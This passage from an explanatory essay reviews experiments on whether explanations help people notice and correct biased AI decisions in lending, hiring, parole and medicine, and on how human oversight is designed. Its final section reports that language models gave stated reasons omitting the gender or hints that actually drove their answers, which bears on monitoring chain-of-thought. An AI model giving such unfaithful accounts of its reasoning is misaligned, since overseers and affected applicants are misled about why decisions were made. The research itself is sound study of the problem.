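The three-rule list uses sex directly, so it predicts arrest for an 18-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a woman of the same age and record. Any reader can see this and object to it, which is an advantage over COMPAS, but the rule still treats the two people differently.

Proxies are harder to spot, because a reader can see that a points table deducts points for a postcode without knowing that most people there belong to one ethnic group. The bank would need data on its applicants to learn this, and an outcome test to measure how much the deduction affects approvals.

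Readable models can also be harder to follow than they look. *No silver bullet* argues that people who read decision trees and rule lists by eye often end up with explanations that contain unnecessary conditions. For example, the three-rule list predicts no arrest for a 40-year-old man with no prior offences. To see why, a reader has to check that each rule fails, and the first rule mentions sex. But his age rules out the first two rules and his record rules out the third, so his sex makes no difference. This is easy to work out with three rules but would be tedious and error-prone with 50. A program can find the shorter explanation quickly, and the result is exactly true of the model because the program works from the rules themselves.

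## Do people who see an explanation notice and correct bias?

Even an accurate explanation of a model changes nothing unless someone acts on it. To study how people respond to a biased model, researchers have measured whether people notice that it is unfair, whether they overrule it in the right cases, and whether their final decisions treat groups more equally. Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on the others.

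Suppose a model advises a loan officer on five men and five women, and recommends approving three of the men and two of the women. The ratio of approval rates is again 0.67. If the officer notices the bias but follows every recommendation, the ratio stays at 0.67. If he also approves one of the women the model recommended refusing, the ratio rises to 1, even if he never noticed any bias. The ratio would still be 1 if that woman later defaulted and another woman he refused would have repaid, so equal approval rates don't show that he overruled the model in the right case.

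Deck and colleagues similarly distinguish between using explanations to observe unfairness and using them to change it. Most early experiments studied only observation, by asking people how fair a model seemed.

### Who notices, and with which explanation

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to judge a model that predicted reoffending. The researchers trained one version on the COMPAS data, with race as an input, and another on data altered to reduce the racial bias. Each worker saw six predictions from one version, with one of four kinds of explanation, and rated how fairly the software had made each prediction on a seven-point scale.

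Two of the explanations described the model in general, by listing the weight of each input or the reoffending rates of different kinds of people in the data. The other two covered the individual case, one by describing similar people and the other by giving "what if" statements, for example that a Black defendant would have received the opposite prediction if he had been white.

On average, the workers noticed the bias. They rated the unaltered model as less fair than the altered one, and rated predictions that a change of race would have reversed as less fair than other predictions. Explanations of the individual case brought out this second difference better than general ones, and "what if" statements seemed to work best. But those statements lowered ratings only among workers who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of the workers thought using race was fair or were neutral,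 and they did not rate the unaltered model lower than the altered one. The advantage of "what if" statements became statistically significant only after the researchers added the workers' views on race to the analysis, so this finding needs to be replicated.

The experiment also made the bias easier to find than it would be at work. Changing the race reversed the model's prediction in 23 cases and made no difference in 992, but the researchers drew two of every worker's six cases from the 23. A person working through the files in order would see about one such case in 44. The workers also had no chance to correct the model, because they made their own prediction before they saw the model's and never made a final decision.

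### Overruling the right recommendations

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023) let people overrule the AI. They recruited 600 people online to read short biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher, with a small bonus for every correct answer. Recruiters make a similar judgment when they decide whom to show a job advertisement.

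Everyone saw the same recommendations, but one group had no explanation. The other two groups saw highlighted words, one from a model that relied on job-related terms such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other from a model that relied on terms associated with gender, such as "husband", "wife" and pronouns. In the 12 biographies behind the main results, both models classified every woman as a teacher and every man as a professor, which was right half the time.

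| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations overruled | 40.4% | 39.0% | 43.5% |
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Female professors called teachers | 41.3% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Male professors called teachers | 21.9% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Women called professors, relative to men | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The last row follows from the study's error rates and works like the bank's ratio, with 1 as parity.

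People who saw gendered words in the explanation thought the AI less fair and overruled it more often, but they were no better at choosing which decisions to overrule. Participants were right in 62% of the cases where they overruled the AI without an explanation, and in 59% with either kind of explanation. Participants wrongly called female professors teachers more often than male professors, and this gap fell from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7. About half of the reduction came from fewer mistakes about women and half from more mistakes about men, and the decisions were no more accurate overall.

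Job-related words widened the same gap to 24.1 points, even though the recommendations and their errors were identical. This is the more worrying result for a bank, because a list of respectable inputs such as income and employment could make a loan officer more willing to follow a model whose errors mostly affect one group.

### Whether final decisions become fairer

In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, Wang, Liang and Yin tested explanations in a housing market. Their 459 participants acted as travel agents who bid for Airbnb listings in New York. They earned most by bidding as low as they could without going below the host's hidden asking price. Some had help from an AI that predicted the asking price. The researchers varied whether this AI had a strong or weak racial bias, and whether it explained its predictions with SHAP values, shown as red and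 blue shading on each item in the listing.

To measure fairness, the researchers expressed each bid as a percentage of the client's budget and subtracted the average bid to white hosts from the average bid to Black hosts. The median difference was −1.1 points without explanations and −2.3 with them, so explanations made the bids less equal. The effect was statistically significant but small, about $2.40 on a budget of $200. The model's bias had a much larger effect, with a median difference of −0.4 points for the weakly biased AI and −8.2 for the strongly biased one.

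The participants also had a financial reason to use race. Black hosts in the data charged less than white hosts even for similar listings, at an average of $135 against $162, so an explanation that pointed to race could seem useful. The researchers removed the AI after ten bids, and the groups' next ten bids did not differ significantly. Wang, Liang and Yin suggest that people may not have learned from the AI because they had too little practice with it and no feedback on its predictions.

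### Loan profiles with a gender or a college

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared a model that uses a protected attribute with one that uses a proxy, which none of the experiments above did. They asked 350 online participants in the United States to predict whether borrowers would repay on time. The data came from about 14,000 real loans on the lending site Prosper. The records didn't include gender, so the researchers assigned it such that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time.

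Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. The model that used gender was directly biased, while the one that used the university was indirectly biased.

Each participant judged ten applicants, received a disclosure about the model, and then judged ten more. Each set contained five men and five women, and the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the men and two of the women, a ratio of 0.67. Most participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart showing how much each item counted for or against the applicant. The disclosure told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also learned which were women's colleges, while the rest got only a general warning about proxies, with zip codes and race as the example.

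Explanations helped people notice direct bias, where the profile gave a gender. Participants who saw explanations rated the model's fairness 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model was 33 percentage points higher. Explanations made no significant difference to either measure when the profile gave a university.

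The effect on participants' own decisions was different. The table shows how each step changed the ratio of women's approvals to men's in those decisions, so a positive number usually means more equal treatment. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| What changed | Profile gives gender | Profile gives university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Bias disclosed, no explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 |
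| Bias and women's colleges disclosed, no explanations | not tested | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosed, with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Bias and women's colleges disclosed, with explanations | not tested | +0.16* |
| Explanations and bias disclosure, compared with neither | +0.01 | −0.03 |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | not tested | +0.03 |

Explanations made decisions less equal in both cases, including the one in which they helped people see the bias. With or without explanations, participants did better than the model's ratio of 0.67, so they corrected some of its bias, but they corrected less when they saw explanations. The drop of 0.13 is about two-fifths of the distance between the model's ratio and parity. It happened mainly because women's approval rate fell, by 13 percentage points when the profile gave gender and by 7 when it gave a university. Men's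 approval rates did not change significantly.

The participants' comments suggest how someone can notice a bias and still go along with it. Many who saw the gender bar wrote that they had tried to ignore it, but some of them then found enough other negative bars to agree with the refusal. Some people took the chart as information about a university's quality. One wrote of a women's college graduate, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." Without explanations, people who mentioned a university relied more on their own opinion of it.

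Disclosures helped most when people also had explanations. Participants who had the charts and learned about both the bias and the women's colleges raised their ratio by 0.16, but ended up only 0.03 above people who had received neither explanations nor disclosures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The disclosures mostly undid the harm that the explanations had done.

Everyone received some disclosure between the two rounds and had also just answered a survey question about whether the AI was fair to both genders. The second-round results therefore reflect the combined effects of the disclosure, the question and practice. People without explanations went through the same two rounds and improved less, which suggests that practice alone doesn't account for the result.

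People who trusted AI more at the start were less likely to see the college-based model as unfair, and they made less equal decisions with both models. Even after the disclosure, one participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

Goyal and colleagues agree with Wang, Liang and Yin that explanations can draw people towards a model's bias. Goyal and colleagues also say the Airbnb study found that this effect continued after people lost access to the AI, but the study found no lasting effect.

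### Showing people the bias itself

A bar chart of a model's inputs leaves people to work out for themselves whether the model is biased. Another approach is to measure the bias and show people the result. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested such a display in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole. None had professional experience of such decisions, and the group had equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women.

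The candidates came from the COMPAS data, but the researchers copied each criminal history for every combination of sex and ethnicity, so no group was more likely to reoffend. Participants decided alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus the display, in varying order.

The display had a line for the AI's overall ethnic bias and bars for each input's contribution to that bias. The measure of bias was the difference between two groups in how often a prediction of reoffending is correct:

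bias = P(reoffends | predicted to reoffend, majority) − P(reoffends | predicted to reoffend, minority)

For use with a real model, Daish and colleagues propose a variant of permutation importance that measures the fall in bias instead of the loss of accuracy:

contribution of an input = bias − average bias after shuffling that input

The experiment used no real model, however. The researchers wrote the advice to recommend granting parole as often as denying it for every type of candidate, so it was right half the time and favoured neither ethnic group. A random number generator produced the bias figures, half high and half low. This design isolates how people react to a warning about bias, but it can't show whether they would overrule a biased model in the right cases, because the warnings were unrelated to whether the advice was wrong.

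For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the gap between groups in accuracy, in the share of candidates denied parole, and in several error rates. They ignored the direction of each gap so that opposite biases would not cancel out. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. The last row gives the average accuracy gap that would occur by chance if people had no bias and were right 60% of the time about every group.

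| | Alone (8 decisions) | With advice (16 decisions) | With advice and display (32 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap, ethnicity | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap, sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap in parole denials, ethnicity | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Gap in parole denials, sex | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Accuracy gap from chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Seven of the ten gaps in the study differed significantly between conditions after correction for multiple tests. Daish and colleagues conclude that the display made people fairer than they were alone, but call its advantage over plain balanced advice marginal.

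The last row of the table casts doubt on both conclusions. A participant deciding alone saw four candidates from each ethnic group, so one extra mistake in one group moved the accuracy gap by 25 points. With the display, the participant saw 16 from each group, and one extra mistake moved the gap by about 6 points. When gaps are measured without regard to direction, they shrink as the number of decisions grows, even if nobody's behaviour changes. The researchers report that they simulated this problem beforehand and found no significant effect. But the observed accuracy gaps are no larger than unbiased people would produce, and they shrink by about as much as unbiased people's gaps would. The gaps for sex also fell, although the display mentioned only ethnicity. To show that the display works, the study would need the same number of decisions in each condition.

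Overall accuracy stayed close to 60% in all three conditions, but the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45.3% when people decided alone to 53.5% with advice and 62.8% with the display. This is a large effect by the usual standards (η² = 0.21, so the condition accounted for about a fifth of the variation left after allowing for differences between people). The 45.3% figure is puzzling because half the candidates reoffended, so anyone who denied parole to at least one candidate and was right more than half the time overall must have been right in more than half of their denials. The average may be this low partly because of how the calculation treated people who denied nobody.

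Participants rated the system less usable with the display (65 out of 100) than with advice alone (73). When asked what they had seen, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

### Why the results differ

One difference between the studies is how much their explanations showed besides gender or race. Schoeffer's and Goyal's teams both made a direct bias visible, but highlighting gendered words narrowed the gaps in Schoeffer's study, while showing a gender bar reduced parity in Goyal's. This is probably because the highlighted words offered little except gender, so anyone who objected to them had hardly any reason left to follow the recommendation. In the loan profiles, gender was one bar among several, and the others gave participants grounds for a refusal that seemed acceptable. The Airbnb listings had 21 items, including race. Most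 credit explanations also show several factors, as the loan profiles and the listings did.

Whether bias is direct or works through a proxy affects whether people notice it more than it affects what they decide. People recognise gender or race in an explanation without help, but they need outside knowledge to recognise a proxy. One of Goyal's participants suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but still couldn't tell from the chart whether the prediction was biased. Others learned which colleges were women's colleges but had trouble remembering. A loan officer would have a harder time with postcodes because there are many more of them.

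The studies also differ in what they count as fair. Goyal and colleagues constructed their data so that women repaid less often. A participant who predicted every loan correctly would therefore have had an average ratio of about 0.67 and failed the four-fifths rule. In the biographies, half of each gender were professors, so a participant who got everything right would have had a ratio of 1. Goyal and colleagues estimated that explanations made decisions 4 percentage points more accurate when the profile gave gender and 2 points more accurate when it gave a university, so a lender who cared only about repayment could count the same explanations as a success.

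All five experiments used members of the public, who had no career or customers at stake. The next section describes a European Commission experiment with professionals. Some of the harm may also come from over-reliance on advice, which affects people who work with unbiased models too.

The disclosures that helped most in Goyal's experiment require information that an explanation doesn't supply. A bank has to run an outcome test before it can tell its loan officers that a model fails the four-fifths rule, and it needs data on who attended particular colleges before it can warn officers about those colleges. A bank with this information could try to correct the model instead of asking each officer to compensate for it. Goyal and colleagues accept that this would be better in principle, but point out that many organisations can only query a supplier's model and can't change it, and that some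 methods of removing bias only hide it.

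## Do explanations keep the decision in human hands?

Most participants in the experiments on biased models had no professional experience with the decisions they made, and many accepted a bias they could see. Banks expect more of loan officers, who make such decisions every day and have the authority to reject the model's advice. Explanations are supposed to help them use that authority well.

Suppose the model gives an applicant a low score, and the explanation shows that most of the deduction comes from an eight-month gap in her employment. Her file shows that she was on parental leave and has gone back to the same job. The loan officer can decide that the gap is weak evidence of whether she will repay, approve the loan and write down why. If she later defaults, he can defend his reasoning or admit it was wrong. Without the explanation, he would have only the score, which he could accept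 or replace with his own guess.

### Authority to override and the ability to judge

The bank's rules give the officer in this example formal authority to overrule the model, and he can tell that this score should be overruled. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and the power to do it. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but can't prevent it.

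An explanation can help the officer understand a score, but it doesn't give him more power to override it. If his manager questions every override, or he has three minutes for each file, he may see exactly why a score is wrong and still sign the refusal.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the debate about autonomous weapons and propose two necessary conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition requires that a system be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The "tracing" condition requires that an outcome always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

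Suppose the bank wants to lend to anyone who can afford the repayments, whatever their sex. Its lending fails the tracking condition if decisions change with an applicant's sex, or if they stay the same after the officer learns that the income figure is wrong. It fails the tracing condition if the bank can't name anyone who approved the model or the refusal.

A bank can meet one condition without the other. If an officer signs whatever the score suggests, every decision can be traced to the officer, but the decisions are no more responsive to the right reasons. A carefully designed points score might respond to the right reasons with no officer involved. Explanations could help with both conditions, since they let people check what a decision responds to and help the responsible person justify it. Whether they help in practice depends on how people use them.

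### Accepting right and wrong advice

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are opposite errors, so the overall rate at which people follow advice can't show how much of each there is. For a yes-or-no decision, a person's accuracy with advice is

accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the share of recommendations that are right, r is the share of right recommendations the person accepts, and w is the share of wrong ones the person accepts. Automation bias raises w, and algorithm aversion lowers r.

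Better decisions don't prove that people have more control over them. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and officers accept 90% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. They make the right decision in 82% of cases. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by 5 percentage points, the officers' accuracy rises to 85%, but they catch only 45% of the model's mistakes instead of 50%.

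Many early successes of explainable AI were ambiguous. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that studies often reported higher accuracy with explanations in tasks where the AI was much better than people and would have done even better alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%.

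A fairer test used 1,626 online workers and three tasks in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Two tasks involved judging whether beer and book reviews were positive, and the third involved answering questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence reached 89%. When they also saw an explanation that highlighted the most influential words, identified with LIME, they reached 88%. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other tasks either.

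On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot and people learned to rely on it less. Better-written explanations didn't solve the problem. For the law questions, one of the researchers wrote a plausible argument for every answer, so even wrong recommendations came with reasons that were hard to fault.

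Clinicians had similar trouble with a biased model. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe a trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. In it, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants used real case histories to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Some AI predictions came from models the researchers deliberately biased, such as one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray each prediction was based on. With a biased model, the heatmap might highlight low bone density, which is a sign of age rather than pneumonia.

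The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI. To benefit from a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the model was relying on bone and then work out what that meant for the prediction.

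A 2026 review of research on medical scans, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

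### Hiring and lending professionals

EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether this oversight prevents discrimination, using professionals who work in hiring and lending. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the three-stage experiment.

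In the first stage, 528 people in Italy and Germany did two tasks that represented working and borrowing. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which an imaginary project turned into 300, and chose how much to give back to the lender.

The researchers then trained two random forests for hiring and two for lending to predict who would do well. In each pair, the "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and the "fair" AI used all of these except gender and nationality.

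Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Of these, 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair AI and 477 had advice from the generic one.

Everyone with an AI saw an overall grade for each applicant and, from LIME, a grade for each characteristic. This made direct bias very visible. In an example of the display, the man had two plus signs next to his gender and the woman had two minus signs next to hers. The researchers also told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

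On their own, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but their preference for Germans did not shrink. The generic AI had learned to favour men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. It moved the professionals' choices against women and Italians, so much that they ended up discriminating against women.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they earned no more than the people who had no AI.

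Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. This fairly describes how often people followed the advice, but it makes the result sound safer than it is. The generic AI still reversed the direction of the gender bias, so people can reject much of a model's advice and still adopt its bias.

Before seeing any applicants, the professionals had stated which kinds they preferred. Sixty percent preferred Germans, and each country's professionals tended to prefer their own nationals. These preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with either AI as with none. That eases the worry that biased people might use fair advice as a baseline and discriminate more precisely. But some people still overrode the fair AI's advice in favour of the kind of applicant they liked, so an explanation that gave nationality no weight did not stop people from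 favouring a nationality themselves. Every choice could be traced to a professional, but many were influenced by a preference about nationality that should have had no part in the decision.

No group received AI advice without explanations, so the experiment can't measure what the explanations added. It shows that explanations were not enough to prevent discrimination, even with an explicit warning about the generic AI. The label "fair" is also too strong for the other AI. The researchers first tried methods from a standard fairness toolkit, but had trouble protecting gender and nationality at the same time, so they left both out of the inputs. Income and the other inputs could still act as proxies, yet the researchers told participants that relying on this AI ensured that they did not discriminate.

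Interviews with 13 of the professionals showed that their authority was limited, as well as their judgement. They saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. A clearer explanation would do little to help a loan officer in that position, because he may already know the recommendation is unfair.

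### How closely people read explanations

An explanation can only help someone who reads it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, but found that many participants hardly looked at the explanations. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final prediction.

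In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed it. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers admit they hid the instruction too well. They also put it in the easiest case, where the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first choice. The reading times are better evidence. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. They spent about half as long on it when the suggestion matched their first choice.

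Skimming an explanation that supports your own view is a sensible way to save time, and these participants did reasonably well. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% on the first choice to 72.3% on the final one, about the same as if they had always followed the AI (73%). But skimming is a serious weakness when the goal is to detect bias. If an officer already doubts an applicant because of where she lives, and the model gives her a low score for the same reason, he has little reason to read the explanation that would reveal the bias.

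When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their minds in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of the cases where it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. Explanations in full sentences made people much more likely to switch, but not always in the right cases. Participants with no experience of AI who read these explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Those with experience were better at telling the difference, switching 51.1% and 36.9% of the time. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory and did not test these subgroup differences.

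### Biased hiring advice, with and without a way round it

Recent studies of recruitment show how much the setting affects whether people resist a biased AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Each set of résumés came from two white and two non-white men with similar qualifications, plus one clearly unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to choose either two white men and one non-white man, or the reverse.

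The researchers simulated the AI's advice. Sometimes it was balanced, and sometimes it favoured one group, either at rates based on real language models or in every recommendation. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more white candidates than non-white ones.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
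| Mostly white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Mostly non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

People showed no significant preference for white or non-white candidates when they received no advice or balanced advice. When the advice was biased, their choices followed it, whichever group it favored. For high-status jobs, advice to interview only non-white candidates lowered their chance of choosing a white majority by about 45 percentage points compared with no advice. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor were affected, so a person who reports distrusting an AI may still be following it.

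Automation bias may not explain all of this, since the candidates were about equally qualified and a participant could reasonably use the advice to break a tie. Each person also saw only two sets with biased advice. A single recommendation of two white candidates looks the same whether it comes from a biased AI or a fair one, because the bias lies in the pattern over many sets. Wilson and colleagues didn't test explanations, which might have revealed the use of race in a single set.

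Experienced recruiters with more freedom did better in Denmark. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI offered a list of 100 candidates. The recruiters could look at the list or skip it, and could then search the database themselves. The table compares the selection rates of available women and men, using the same kind of ratio as for the bank:

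| How candidates were chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI's top candidates, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list and also searched | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the list improved on it. The candidates they picked from it had a ratio of 0.79, and those they found afterwards by searching had one of 0.88. The site hid candidates' names, photos and gender, so the recruiters couldn't easily have balanced the numbers on purpose.

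The recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on a vacancy's industry and how difficult it looked. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore be partly due to which vacancies they chose. The AI's own top candidates were already slightly more balanced in the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list (0.71) than in all vacancies (0.70). The improvement over the AI alone is much larger and harder to attribute to the choice of vacancies.

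A likely reason the Danish result differed from the American one is that the Danish recruiters could look beyond what the AI offered. They had a database of more than 180,000 CVs, whereas Wilson's participants had four qualified candidates and four minutes. The Danish study didn't test explanations either, so they can't account for its good result. A loan officer is closer to the American participants, since he has to accept or refuse the applicant in front of him. The bank could give him some of the recruiters' freedom by letting him ask for more documents, offer a smaller loan or call the applicant.

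### Control over the last step only

These studies all look at the moment when a person accepts or rejects a recommendation. AI can also influence a decision long before then. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in recruitment. Nearly all felt that they made the hiring decisions themselves, and one said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?"

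Their descriptions of the work were less reassuring. AI tools wrote job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides for the answers. They also summarised interviews for hiring managers, who rarely checked the transcripts. One recruiter "almost blindly" moved forward the 15% of candidates that an AI agent had approved, but still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent did what she told it.

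She is right about responsibility, and her case would meet the tracing condition. But she can't judge whether the agent rejected good candidates if she never looks at them. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the criteria and information that people use to decide. An explanation of the final recommendation would not reveal this influence. It might show that a candidate scored badly on "communication" without showing that an AI had added communication to the scoring guide or left the candidate's best answer out of the summary.

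Some recruiters had little choice about using these tools because their managers had made AI use a company goal. The interviews also suggested that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing the skills they would need to catch an AI's mistakes. This evidence shows that feeling in control is a poor measure of how much control someone has. But it comes from a small group of AI users describing their own work, so it can't show how many decisions would have been different without AI.

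### How design can help

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these experiments tested poor forms of it. Participants got a recommendation, with or without an explanation, and had to work out for themselves what to do with it.

One alternative is to have people decide before they see the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which this and similar techniques reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although participants liked the techniques less. Another experiment they cite found that people made better decisions this way. However, people grow attached to their first answer. In Spillner and colleagues' own data, each doubling of the time spent on the first choice cut the odds of switching by 18%. Participants kept a wrong first answer in about half of the cases where the AI had the right one. A bank that adopted this method might therefore reduce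 automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

Training may also help, though the evidence is thin. Before screening résumés, some of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between race and status. This appeared to make them about 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

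The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre asked for guidance on when to override an AI. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest basing overrides on factors that only people can judge, and reviewing the overrides for bias. The bank could let its officer overrule a score because of a mistake on the form or a fact missing from the model's data, such as the parental leave, and require him to record which. It could then compare how often officers overrule refusals for each group. This would not stop an officer from inventing a reason, but over a few hundred files it would show whether his exceptions mostly benefited people like himself.

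The same professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Feedback may not make explanations more useful, since Bansal's participants found out after every answer whether they were right and still gained nothing from explanations. Feedback is also slow in lending, where a default may take years, but approval rates are available much sooner. Each month, a bank could show an officer that he had approved 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, and ask him to look at those files again.

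Gaube and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a framework from a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, someone checks individual outputs and can stop or change them. In systemic oversight, people track results over days or weeks, which can lead them to retrain the model or reorganise the work. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. At the bank, these would be the jobs of the loan officer, an analyst who monitors approvals and overrides, and a compliance officer who can order changes.

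Under this division, someone who can see the whole pattern looks for group bias, and the officer can concentrate on facts about the applicant that the model has missed. Explanations are one of several technical aids in the framework, along with warnings and measures of the model's uncertainty. Gaube and colleagues also treat time and workload as part of the design. An officer with three minutes for each file may need more time more urgently than a better explanation. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a signature on every file would not count as success. They have illustrated the framework with examples but not tested it in a working organisation, and they do not settle what should happen where effective oversight is impossible.

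## Do language models' stated reasons reveal their biases?

A bank could replace its credit model with a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The loan officer could give it the application and ask for a decision with reasons. The model would reply in ordinary sentences, so he wouldn't have to interpret a bar chart. Many of these models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Some researchers have proposed reading these steps to catch improper decisions.

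A language model's stated reasons come from the same model as the decision, whereas LIME and SHAP describe a model from outside and can get it wrong. But the stated reasons are also output, and they can leave out things that affected the answer. Steps written before the answer can influence it, because the model uses them as input when it continues. The applicant's name is still in the input too, and it can affect both the steps and the decision without appearing in either.

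In an early demonstration in 2023, Turpin and colleagues added text to questions to hint at a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the hint, but their explanations didn't mention it (Mehta, 2026, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*).

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, based on that work, of the same problem with gender. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was 54, intelligent and compassionate. The other was 26, liked helping people and was good at solving problems. When the younger candidate was a woman and the older one a man, the model chose the younger one 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the younger one 30% of the time. The model's explanations often cited skills and age but never gender. After the swap, one explanation counted the older candidate's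 age in her favour.

Matton and colleagues define the faithfulness of such explanations as a correlation:

faithfulness = correlation between each fact's effect on the answer and how often the explanations cite it

Gender lowers the score here because it had a large effect on the answers, but the explanations cited it 0% of the time. To judge the explanations, the researchers have to measure such effects with an outcome test, in which they change the facts and see whether the answers change.

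### Fair in a simple test, biased in a realistic one

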